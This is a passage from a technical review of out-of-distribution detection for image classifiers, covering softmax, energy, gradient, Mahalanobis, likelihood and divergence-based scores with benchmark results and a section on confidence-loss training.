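| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| MNIST digits | Handwritten characters | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST digits | Printed letters | 85% | 92% |
| Newsgroup posts on 15 subjects | Posts on five other subjects | 75% | 65% |
| Newspaper text, tagged by part of speech | Words from weblogs | 61% | 93% |

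Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs were unusually close to the training data. The baseline works well when unfamiliar inputs look very different from the training data and much less well when they resemble it, which is also when a person is least likely to notice the problem.

The same score also detected the classifier's mistakes on ordinary test images, with AUROCs of 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. This is useful to a developer who wants to withhold wrong answers of any kind.

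Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the KL divergence from uniform, and found that its results correlated highly with those of the maximum probability. This is probably because a high maximum probability confines the divergence to a narrow range. With ten classes and a maximum probability of 0.5, D(p‖u) can lie anywhere from 0.51 to 1.61. At 0.91 the range narrows to between 1.80 and 2.00, and at 0.99 to between 2.22 and 2.25. Most outputs of a well-trained classifier are very confident, and for those the two scores give almost the same ranking. In a separate paper, *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016), they applied the divergence to adversarial images and acknowledged that an attacker could already bypass it.

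Researchers still use these scores as baselines. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies pretrained models for tabular data, includes maximum probability and entropy among the detectors it compares.

### Confident errors and the size of the logits

Scores of this kind cannot catch an unfamiliar input that the classifier labels confidently. If the classifier gives a noise image a probability of 0.91 for one digit, D(p‖u) is at least 1.80. A real digit with its probability split evenly between 4 and 9 scores only 1.61, so any threshold that accepts the digit also accepts the noise. For the scaled inputs in the proof by Hein and colleagues, D(p‖u) rises to its maximum and D(u‖p) grows without limit.

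One possible remedy is to use information that the softmax discards. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 0.5, −1.8 and −4 for "cat", "dog" and "horse" give the same probabilities as the earlier logits of 4.5, 2.2 and 0. If familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits, a score based on p alone cannot reflect that.

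Two common scores do. The maximum-logit score is just the largest logit, here 4.5 in one case and 0.5 in the other. The energy score combines all the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(logit),

with low energy meaning familiar. The negative energies in the example are 4.61 and 0.61. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show how the quantities are related:

log(largest probability) = largest logit + E(x).

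On familiar inputs the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so the two partly cancel in the sum. Liu and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier whose confidence was 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number. The negative energies, 11.19 and 7.11, were much easier to tell apart.

Across six sets of unfamiliar images, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 of that classifier from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six sets, textures and house numbers. Most of the benefit was therefore at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) also reports that the softmax can collapse useful structure in the logits, which gives the maximum logit an advantage.

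Liu and colleagues argue that energy is in theory aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that high-energy inputs are improbable. The training loss does not guarantee this, because cross-entropy depends on the logits only through the softmax. A network could add any constant to all the logits of any input, changing its energy but not its loss. Trained networks have been observed to give familiar images lower energy in many cases, but this tendency can fail on a new kind of input.

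Energy also has a direct connection to the KL divergence. Writing D(u‖p) in terms of logits gives

D(u‖p) = −E(x) − (average logit) − log K.

So D(u‖p) is the negative energy measured from the average logit, which removes the overall level that the energy score was meant to preserve. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define a similar score, LogitGap, as the average gap between the largest logit and all the others. They studied CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text, and found that the average logit was often similar for familiar and unfamiliar images, but familiar images had a higher peak and lower values elsewhere.

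They also found that the logits of the least likely classes overlapped heavily between the two groups and mostly added noise. This is a practical objection to D(u‖p), which gives those classes as much weight as any other. They therefore average the gap over only the top N logits. They choose N using at most 100 familiar images and simulated unfamiliar ones, which they make by blending features and adding noise.

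Liang and colleagues report that LogitGap detects out-of-distribution inputs better than maximum logit or energy. They also prove that it does at least as well as the maximum softmax probability if the softmax temperature exceeds 2(K−1), where K is the number of classes. For ImageNet's thousand classes, that threshold is nearly 2,000, while the usual temperature is 1, so the support for LogitGap in normal use is experimental.

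### The gradient of the divergence

GradNorm uses D(u‖p) indirectly. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) measure how fast the divergence would change as the classifier's weights change. They expected this gradient to be larger for familiar inputs, whose outputs are further from uniform.

For the last layer the calculation is short. Let h be the list of internal features that enters this layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The derivative of D(u‖p) with respect to the logit of class c is p_c − 1/K, so the derivative with respect to the weight that connects feature i to class c is h_i(p_c − 1/K). GradNorm adds up the absolute values of these derivatives, and the sum separates into two factors:

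GradNorm = (Σ |h_i|) · (Σ |p_c − 1/K|).

The first factor measures the size of the features, and the second measures how far the output is from uniform. In the ten-class examples, the second factor is 1.62 for the concentrated output, 0.80 for the scattered one and 1.60 for the tie. It cannot exceed 2, so tiny probabilities do not dominate it, even though GradNorm starts from D(u‖p).

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on an ImageNet classifier, with plants, scenes and textures as the unfamiliar images. It was the best method in the comparison, with an average FPR95 of 54.7%, against 77.0% for the maximum softmax probability and 71.0% for energy. It still accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images. Using D(u‖p) directly as a score worked much less well than using its gradient. GradNorm also did worse on larger networks. Its AUROC was 84.2% for the smallest of five related networks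 and 78.9% for one twice as deep and three times as wide.

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, argue that the gradient contributes nothing. The second factor is twice the total variation distance between p and u, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and neither factor requires a gradient. They tested the factors separately, and the table gives the average AUROCs, first over six pairings of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs, then over four sets of unfamiliar images for an ImageNet classifier.

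| Score | Small datasets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| Sum of squared probabilities | 93.3% | 79.9% |
| Total variation distance from uniform | 93.5% | 81.6% |
| Energy | 91.0% | 82.7% |
| GradNorm (feature size × total variation) | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| Feature size × energy | 89.6% | 87.9% |

Multiplying by feature size hurts on the small datasets but helps on ImageNet, where feature size times energy beats GradNorm on all four sets of images. Huang and colleagues' results also count against the idea that gradients measure how much a network would have to relearn. When they used the gradient of every layer instead of only the last, the FPR95 rose from 54.7% to 69.4%.

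The three scores that use only the probabilities differ by at most 2.4 points on ImageNet and 0.3 on the small datasets. The sum of squared probabilities gives the same ranking as collision entropy, −log Σ p², which *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists as one of several alternatives to ordinary entropy. On this evidence, the formula used to measure distance from uniform matters much less than whether the score also uses information beyond the probabilities.

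### When some classes are much more common than others

The uniform distribution is a natural reference only if the classes are about equally common in training. Kang and colleagues found that the output on unfamiliar inputs often drifts towards the class frequencies of the training set. Suppose 80% of the requests to a voice assistant concern alarms, 10% the weather and 10% reminders. If a classifier could extract no information from a request, its best output would be (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). That output has a divergence of 0.46 from the uniform distribution but zero from the class frequencies, r.

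*Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019) tested this substitution on a classifier of requests to a dialogue system. Annotators who had seen examples of every supported request wrote about 4,600 sentences that matched none of them, such as a request to send somebody money. Replacing D(p‖u) with D(p‖r) raised the AUROC from 76.9% to 95.8%. On a second dataset, with almost equal class sizes, the two scores were practically the same, as expected.

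The new reference has the drawback of favouring predictions of rare classes. An output with all its probability on class c has a divergence of log(1/r_c) from the class frequencies, which in the three-class example is 0.22 nats for "alarm" and 2.30 for "weather". Even a perfectly confident and correct "alarm" is therefore close to the refusal threshold, while an unfamiliar sentence that the classifier confidently labels "weather" is easily accepted. A separate threshold for each predicted class would reduce the problem.

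Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, also replace the uniform distribution with the class frequencies in GradNorm, and they offer a theoretical reason for doing so. If unfamiliar inputs are statistically independent of the known classes, Bayes' rule implies that the probability of each class given such an input equals that class's frequency. They then treat the softmax output as equal to this probability. If that were exactly true, every unfamiliar input would produce the same output and detection would be easy. Real networks make confident errors, so the equality does not hold exactly. The argument therefore supports the class frequencies as a better reference than the uniform distribution, but it does not guarantee good detection.

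Their experiments fit that reading. They trained a classifier on a version of ImageNet in which a few classes had most of the images. Using the class frequencies as the reference raised GradNorm's average AUROC from 71.3% to 76.1% and lowered its FPR95 from 80% to 70%. A similar correction to the maximum softmax probability raised its AUROC only from 60.0% to 60.7%, and on textures it stayed at 43%, below chance. Multiplying the energy score by a weight that shrinks as the output approaches the class frequencies raised its AUROC from 59.9% to 73.0%.

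### Many similar classes

A classifier with hundreds of classes often splits its probability among several that look alike, even when the image is ordinary. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, point out that the maximum softmax probability then causes false alarms. Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite earlier measurements in which the score's FPR95 rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with 1,000.

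In principle, the divergence from uniform should handle probability split among similar classes better than the maximum probability does. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes divides its probability equally among five similar birds. The largest probability is only 0.2, but D(p‖u) is log 200 ≈ 5.30, out of a possible 6.91. If instead one class has 0.2 and the other 999 share the rest equally, D(p‖u) is 0.88. Total variation distance separates these two outputs just as clearly, yet in the tests by Igoe and colleagues it beat the maximum probability by only 2.4 points on ImageNet. A likely reason is that classifiers also tend to concentrate their probability on a few classes when given unfamiliar images.

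Hendrycks and colleagues propose a more specific reference, called KL matching. The developer runs a set of held-out familiar images through the classifier, groups them by predicted class, and averages the softmax outputs in each group. The images need no labels. The average for class k is a template d_k, and the score for a new input is its divergence from the nearest template:

score(x) = min over k of D(p‖d_k).

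A large score now means an unfamiliar input, so the system abstains when the score is high.

For example, suppose a ten-class animal classifier often confuses huskies with wolves. The template for "husky" gives 0.55 to husky, 0.37 to wolf and 0.01 to each of the other eight classes, and the template for "wolf" swaps the husky and wolf values. An output tied between husky and wolf then scores 0.10, while an output with 0.5 on husky and the rest spread evenly over the other nine classes scores 0.61. Both outputs have a confidence of 50%, but KL matching treats the husky–wolf tie as normal for this classifier.

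However, a template is an average, and individual outputs can differ from it in either direction. If the classifier gives an unmistakable husky a probability of 1, the score is log(1/0.55) ≈ 0.60, almost the same as for the scattered output, so a threshold can barely separate the two. The method works best for classes whose outputs vary little from image to image.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared KL matching with the maximum logit and the maximum probability on two classifiers, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, which has 365 scene categories.

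| Score | AUROC, ImageNet | AUROC, Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.2% | 76.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| KL matching | 88.7% | 85.8% |

KL matching's lead on ImageNet comes from one of the six test sets, which consists of computer-generated blobs. KL matching scored 99% on that set, against 79% for the maximum logit. On the other five sets, the maximum logit averaged 89% and KL matching 87%. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the maximum logit because the two methods perform similarly and KL matching needs extra data. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are quite distinct, the maximum logit beat the maximum probability by only 0.14 points, so its advantage would have been easy to miss in small experiments.

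Yang and colleagues add that the computation required for KL matching grows with the square of the number of classes, since the system compares K probabilities with each of K templates. That is about a million terms per image for ImageNet, which is manageable, but 2.5 billion for a classifier with 50,000 classes.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) explains why the softmax handles ambiguity better than novelty. A digit classifier can learn to split its probability between 1 and 7 for a stroke halfway between them, because the training data contain similar strokes with both labels. But it is not trained to lower its confidence for a picture of a coat. Researchers call uncertainty about the stroke aleatoric and uncertainty about the coat epistemic.

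If the classifier also divides its probability equally between 1 and 7 for the coat, the two outputs are identical, and every score computed from p gives the coat and the stroke the same value, whatever reference distribution it uses. The maximum logit and the energy could still differ, but only if the coat produces logits of a different size.

Common benchmarks largely hide this problem because their images are mostly clear. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) introduces Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images that each blend two digits. Each image was made by encoding two digits as short lists of numbers, mixing the lists and decoding the result. Several labels for each image were drawn from the predictions of a group of digit classifiers, and images that looked like junk were removed. Mixing Ambiguous-MNIST equally with ordinary digits produces Dirty-MNIST.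 A classifier trained on Dirty-MNIST should give high-entropy predictions for the ambiguous half of its familiar inputs, so a detector that abstains on high entropy will refuse many familiar inputs.

The recent work reviewed in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* used entropy or confidence without checking for this confusion. AUROCs from clean benchmarks therefore probably overstate performance on data with many borderline cases, such as hurried handwriting.

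How much the confusion matters depends on what happens after a refusal. If a person reads every input the system refuses, ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs both get the human review they need. But if the developer treats a rise in refusals as a sign of new kinds of input, they won't be able to tell a week of bad handwriting from a week of letters mixed in with the digits.

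## Measuring distance in features, densities and repeated predictions

An image of a coat and an ambiguous pen stroke may get the same softmax output but differ in the network's earlier layers, so a detector can measure distance there. It can also use a separate model to estimate how probable each image is, or compare two predictions for the same input.

### Distance in the network's features

The layer before the logits turns an input x into a list of numbers f(x), its features. In a trained network the features of each class tend to form a cluster. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far a new input lies from the nearest cluster. They compute the mean μ_c of the training features for each class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how the features vary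 around those means. The squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

m² = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

and the system abstains when the smallest m² over all classes is too large.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar inputs vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25, and the "cat" cluster is centred on (0, 0). Inputs at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the centre, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 16.

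Half of m² is a KL divergence. Let A and B be Gaussian distributions over d features, with means a and b and the same covariance Σ. The log of the ratio of their densities at a point z is

½ (z − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − b) − ½ (z − a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − a).

If z is drawn from A, the product in the second term averages d, and the product in the first averages d plus (a − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − b), because b is not the centre of A. The d's cancel, which leaves

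D(A‖B) = ½ (a − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − b).

With a = f(x) and b = μ_c, this KL divergence is m²/2. So the score is the average evidence that members of an imaginary new class, centred on the input and with the same spread as the known classes, would give against belonging to class c. In the example, the score is 0.5 nats for one input and 8 for the other. Swapping the arguments doesn't change the result, which is unusual for a KL divergence.

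All this assumes that the features are Gaussian with a common covariance. Lee and colleagues point out that such data lead to a softmax classifier, but the converse doesn't follow, and they say only that the features "might" be Gaussian. They support this by showing that assigning each image to the nearest class mean is about as accurate as using the softmax.

They tested the score on a CIFAR-10 network, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD data.

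| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.9% | 68% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 93.9% | 45% |
| The same, after adjusting the pixels | 98.3% | 8% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 98.4% | 9% |
| Several layers, after adjusting the pixels | 99.1% | 4% |

The adjustment moves every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, which separates familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly. Lee and colleagues combined the layers by learning a weight for each from 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images. The OOD images came from the same source as the test. When they tuned on adversarial images instead, the FPR95 in the last row rose from 4% to 24%, and for a CIFAR-100 network it rose from 8% to 58%.

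In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much this kind of tuning inflates a detector's score. They fitted detectors on half of an OOD dataset and tested them on the other half, then repeated the test with detectors fitted only on other OOD datasets. The AUROC of a linear detector using all the features fell from 98.9% to 91.7% on ImageNet, and from 94.5% to 74.7% on CIFAR-100. The detector had mostly learned to recognise one particular dataset. Choosing a single constant on the benchmark's designated validation set caused no such problem, so modest tuning seems safe.

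### Likelihood and typicality

A generative model learns from unlabelled images how probable each possible image is, so a direct defence is to abstain on improbable images. This defence can miss out-of-distribution inputs. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

This can happen even to a perfect model. If the model has learned the training distribution P exactly, the average log-likelihood of familiar images is −H(P). For images from another distribution Q it is

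−H(Q) − D(Q‖P),

by the same relation between entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence as before, with densities in place of probabilities. The unfamiliar images therefore score higher whenever H(P) − H(Q) is greater than D(Q‖P). In other words, they can differ a great deal from the training data and still look more probable, provided they are much less varied.

Suppose images have 3,072 pixel values, as CIFAR-10 photographs do, and each value in a familiar image is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unfamiliar images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. Under the familiar distribution P, the average log-density is −1.42 per value for familiar images and −1.04 for unfamiliar ones, so the unfamiliar images score about 1,150 nats higher per image. Yet the divergence D(Q‖P), where Q is the unfamiliar distribution, is about 980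 nats, which means the two kinds of image are very easy to tell apart. Nalisnick and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the house numbers, whose pixel values have about the same average as those of CIFAR-10 but vary less.

The same researchers proposed a typicality test as a remedy. It compares a batch's average log-likelihood with the training data's average, and rejects the batch if they differ too much in either direction. The batch can be a single image. In the example, a familiar image almost always averages between −1.45 and −1.39 per value, so the test rejects a dull image at −1.04.

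The test still reduces an image to one number, though. A chequerboard whose values are all 1 or −1 passes because its average log-density is exactly −1.42, although it looks nothing like any familiar image. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that typicality has several definitions, which can lead to very different decisions, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

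They also show that a better density model can be a worse detector. Suppose familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with variance 1. The model that best fits the familiar inputs is centred on 0, but it gives −2 and 2 the same density. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar inputs poorly but detects unfamiliar ones better, because its density falls steadily towards the unfamiliar side. Li and colleagues found something similar with real features. In the Gaussian clusters behind the Mahalanobis score, they gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all features alike. The fit to ImageNet got worse, but detection improved at every step.

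### How much each input adds to a divergence

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is OOD depend on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x | ID), and a generative model trained on familiar data supplies only the denominator. Garg, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *In- or Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dual Divergence Estimation*, estimate the log of a similar ratio without modelling either density. They take a batch of test inputs from an unknown distribution Q and a reference set from the familiar distribution P, and use a formula that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1975:

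D(Q‖P) = max over f of [ average of f under Q − log(average of exp(f) under P) ].

The function f can assign any number to each input, as long as the averages are finite. The expression is largest when f(x) equals log(q(x)/p(x)) plus any constant. Maximising it therefore gives an estimate of the divergence and also a score for every input in the batch.

In the earlier batch, where "cat" rose from 10% to 20% of the labels, the best f is log 2 ≈ 0.69 for a cat and log(0.8/0.9) ≈ −0.12 for anything else. The second term of the formula is then zero, and the first is 0.2 × 0.69 − 0.8 × 0.12 ≈ 0.044, the same divergence as before. The scores show that cats caused the alarm, but they can't distinguish the extra cats from the usual ones because all cats get the same score.

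In practice, f is a small neural network applied to the classifier's internal representation of each image. The system rejects test inputs that score higher than every reference input or, in a second version, higher than a smoothed maximum, log Σ exp(f), over the N reference inputs. For the second version, Garg and colleagues prove that the rejected inputs have an estimated divergence of more than log N from the reference set, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 images. This guarantee covers only the estimate, and a flexible enough f could separate two finite samples of ordinary photographs. Garg and colleagues saw this happen when they trained f for thousands of steps, and they recommend stopping after a few hundred.

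They tested the method on an ImageNet classifier with 51 sets of unfamiliar images, including scenery, brain scans, playing cards and QR codes.

| Method | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Dual KL estimate | 4% |
| ReAct (limits unusually large features) | 18% |
| Energy | 25% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 32% |
| KL matching | 46% |
| GradNorm | 87% |

A detector's reputation can depend heavily on a handful of test sets. GradNorm averaged about 55% on the four usual sets of plants, scenes and textures, in line with Huang and colleagues' result. It averaged about 90% on the other 47 sets and accepted every CAPTCHA image.

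The comparison gives the dual estimate an advantage, because it learns from a whole batch of unfamiliar images before scoring any of them, while the other methods score each image separately. When Garg and colleagues mixed 3,000 ordinary images into each test set, the FPR95 rose to 10%. When they trained f in advance on artificially altered ImageNet images, so that it could score inputs one at a time, the FPR95 was 12%, which is still better than the alternatives but by a smaller margin. With only 100 reference images, the FPR95 was 31%.

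### An image and its mirror image

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when it is flipped from left to right, so a reliable classifier should give nearly the same output for both versions. In *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) compute the softmax output F(x) for the original and F(t(x)) for the flipped copy, and reject the image if D(F(x)‖F(t(x))) exceeds a threshold.

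Suppose the original gets probabilities of (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) for "cat", "dog" and "horse". If the flipped copy gets (0.88, 0.10, 0.02), the divergence is 0.004. If it gets (0.30, 0.65, 0.05), the divergence is 0.79. The original's maximum softmax probability is 0.90 in both cases, so a test based on that alone would not distinguish them.

Bahat and colleagues tested the method against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest alteration that changes the classifier's answer. When the attacker did not know about the detector, the detector's AUROC was 97% on ImageNet and between 94% and 98% on two CIFAR-10 networks. Slight zooming worked almost as well as flipping. Other measures of the difference between the outputs worked almost as well as the KL divergence, so it is convenient here but not essential.

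The gain was small for ordinary mistakes. On ImageNet, the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 85.2%, compared with 84.2% for the maximum softmax probability. This is probably because an adversarial alteration depends on precise pixel positions, which flipping disturbs, while a dog that looks like a wolf still looks like one when the image is flipped.

When the detector was set to reject 1% of ordinary images, an attacker who knew about the flip evaded it on every image. Bahat and colleagues then lowered the softmax temperature to 0.12, which makes the comparison depend mostly on the few leading classes. For attacks aimed at one particular wrong class, the success rate fell to 53%, and the average alteration grew from 1.6 to 7.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, enough for a person to notice. For attacks aimed at any wrong class, the alterations needed were still hard to see.

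None of these experiments used unfamiliar images. If a network labels a teapot "cat" with high confidence, it may well do the same for the teapot's reflection, and the test then accepts the teapot image. The transformation must also preserve the meaning of the input, which rules out a left-right flip for handwritten digits.

### Comparing the output with the hidden layers

An adversarial image made from a 5 still looks like a 5, even though the classifier answers 6. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, reasoned that its hidden features should therefore be unusually untypical of a 6 and unusually typical of some other digit. Their detector combines the two signs in one KL divergence:

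1. After training, pass the training images through the network and record the values in a hidden layer. Fit a probability density to these values for each class.
2. For a new image, note the predicted class, here 6. Among the other classes, find the one whose density is highest at the image's hidden values, here 5.
3. Rescale the densities for 6 and 5 so that they sum to one, and call the result P.
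4. Rescale the softmax probabilities for 6 and 5 in the same way, and call the result Q.
5. Abstain if D(P‖Q) exceeds a threshold.

For example, suppose the softmax assigns a probability of 0.96 to a 6 and 0.04 to a 5, but the hidden values are three times as probable for a 5 as for a 6. Then P is (0.25, 0.75), Q is (0.96, 0.04), and the divergence is 1.86. For a genuine 6 with the same softmax output and P equal to (0.99, 0.01), the divergence is 0.02. Miller and colleagues found that this order of the arguments detected attacks better than the reverse order, and slightly better than a symmetric version.

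They then improved the detector in stages. Against a simple attack on CIFAR-10, the basic version had an AUROC of 83%. Taking the largest divergence over several layers raised it to 88%. Giving more weight to pairs of classes that the classifier rarely confuses raised it to 92%, because apparent confusion between a truck and a frog is more suspicious than between a cat and a dog. The final version fits densities to pairs of features, so that hundreds of normal values don't mask a few odd ones. It reached 93% on the same attack and 91% on the Carlini–Wagner attack. At a threshold where it refused 12% of ordinary images, it caught 81% of the Carlini–Wagner images.

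A crude rule can sometimes perform about as well as a more complex method. One attack on MNIST leaves stray white dots, and counting the separate white regions in each image detected it with an AUROC of 97%. The version with class weights reached 94%, and only the final version beat the counting rule, at 99%.

Miller and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew the detector, and at most about a quarter of the attempts succeeded. But this attacker changed one pixel value at a time and kept each change that helped, which is a slow and fairly weak way to search. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a stronger attacker could do.

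The method is also poorly suited to unfamiliar inputs because P depends only on the ratio between two densities. A teapot may be extremely improbable as a 6 and a hundred times less probable as a 5, and P is then (0.99, 0.01), just as for a genuine 6. The Mahalanobis score would flag that teapot because it depends on the distance itself.

### Standings on OpenOOD

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the largest recent comparison on the OpenOOD benchmark, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks that shared one architecture but differed in training. For each network, they ranked the detectors by average AUROC over eight OOD test sets.

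SCALE, which rescales the features before computing an energy score, came first with an average rank of 5.2. GRAM, which checks correlations between features throughout the network, came second with 6.5. KL matching, the maximum softmax probability and GradNorm were among the lower-ranked methods. However, KL matching was the only method that Krumpl and colleagues name as showing no decline on the most accurate networks. SCALE declined sharply on them because newer training methods change the feature patterns it relies on.

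GRAM's results also show that the extra layers help separate OOD images from misclassified ID images. The maximum softmax probability separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 91%, but from misclassified ones with only 68%. For GRAM, both figures were 90%, so it rarely confuses a difficult image with an unfamiliar one.

Near-OOD data remain the hardest for every family of methods. *RankOOD* (2025) reproduces OpenOOD results for a 200-class subset of ImageNet. It uses OpenOOD's definition of FPR95, which counts familiar images that are refused. The maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 55% on near-OOD data and 35% on far-OOD data, while GradNorm had 83% and 66%.

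No detector performs best in every setting. Krumpl and colleagues found that the type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the match between detector and network another 21%, far more than the choice of detector alone. They consider the top of the published rankings a reasonable guide for networks trained in the standard way. For other networks, they recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, or a test on the network in question.

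Lee and Kang's VarRatio is a distance score that needs no tuning. It takes the log of the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance and subtracts the log of the variance of the distances across all classes. The reasoning is that a familiar image should be close to one class and far from most others. Its average AUROC was 89% on ImageNet and 81% on CIFAR-100, and it beat a recent version of the Mahalanobis score on 16 of 17 networks.

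### Whether these scores measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot fix the underlying problem. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, but those features may not separate them from other inputs. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, so it never had to learn to tell cats from dogs. When they then showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 54%, barely above chance.

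To find out how much of the error comes from the features themselves, they trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features, using labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. Even this "oracle" made errors on difficult test sets, and they call these errors irreducible. For one of the largest vision models, pretrained on images from across the internet, the error on a near-OOD set was still above 5%. "Irreducible" is a little too strong, because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

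A second source of error is that the features that matter aren't known in advance. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved detection with the Mahalanobis score by more than ten points on average, but the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. Scores based on the output have a related problem with familiar inputs that produce uncertain predictions. They separated ImageNet photographs containing several objects from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

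Later experiments mostly support this diagnosis. *MOOD* (2026) examined networks that predict the properties of materials. On two of five tasks, a classifier trained with OOD examples detected a weak signal in the features, with an AUROC of 60%, where ordinary detectors had missed it. On the other three it found no signal, so no choice of score is likely to help. Lee and Kang's results are more mixed. On CIFAR-100, a detector fitted to some OOD datasets did worse on a new one than VarRatio, which uses no OOD data. On ImageNet it did 2.5 points better than VarRatio, so some of what distinguishes unfamiliar images there carries over between datasets.

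Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, shows that a faulty benchmark can produce the same symptoms. One detector had an AUROC of 33% on a set of office documents, far below chance. The memos it was supposed to reject were in the training data, so it was right to accept them. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC was 91%. But the gap that Li and colleagues describe remained. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier with access to OOD labels reached AUROCs between 87% and 100%, and no detector without those labels matched it.

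Despite this objection, an AUROC of 90% on far-OOD images is still useful, whatever the score measures. But the objection does mean that a good result on one kind of unfamiliar input is weak evidence of how well a score will work on another. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. The dual KL estimate comes closest because it compares familiar inputs with a sample of the new ones, but it needs a batch of unfamiliar inputs to do this.

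## Training a classifier to be uncertain away from its data

Cross-entropy sets no target for a classifier's output on images unlike its training data. A developer can set one by adding unfamiliar images, called outliers, to the training data and penalising confident answers on them. If this works, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability can be enough to detect unfamiliar images.

### The confidence loss

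Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed the loss that most later work builds on. (Four of them went on to propose the Mahalanobis score.) They train the classifier to minimise

(average of −log p_y on ID examples) + β · (average of D(u‖p) on outliers),

where p_y is the probability of the correct label, u is the uniform distribution over the K classes, and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. They call the sum the confidence loss.

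As in the GradNorm calculation, the derivative of the divergence in the second term, D(u‖p), with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − 1/K, where p_k comes from the negative energy and −1/K from the average logit. Gradient descent on this term therefore lowers the logit of every class whose probability is above 1/K and raises the logit of every class below it, until all the probabilities are equal. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives a noise image a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the rest. The derivative is 0.81 for the first class and −0.09 for each of the others, so a step of size 1 on the logits lowers the top probability to 0.80.

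The order of the arguments matters because the derivative of D(p‖u), which is p_k(log p_k + H(p)), almost vanishes when the output is very confident. At a confidence of 0.9999, the derivative for the leading logit is about 0.001 with D(p‖u) but 0.90 with D(u‖p). Training on D(p‖u) would therefore barely correct the worst cases of overconfidence.

### One dataset as the outliers

Lee and colleagues trained 13-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, using each dataset as the outliers for the other. They tested the networks on the outlier dataset and on datasets the networks had not seen, including TinyImageNet (small photographs of 200 kinds of object) and LSUN (photographs of scenes). The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that the detector rejected when it accepted 95% of familiar ones. This share equals 100% minus the FPR95. The last column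 gives the results when a generator made the outliers.

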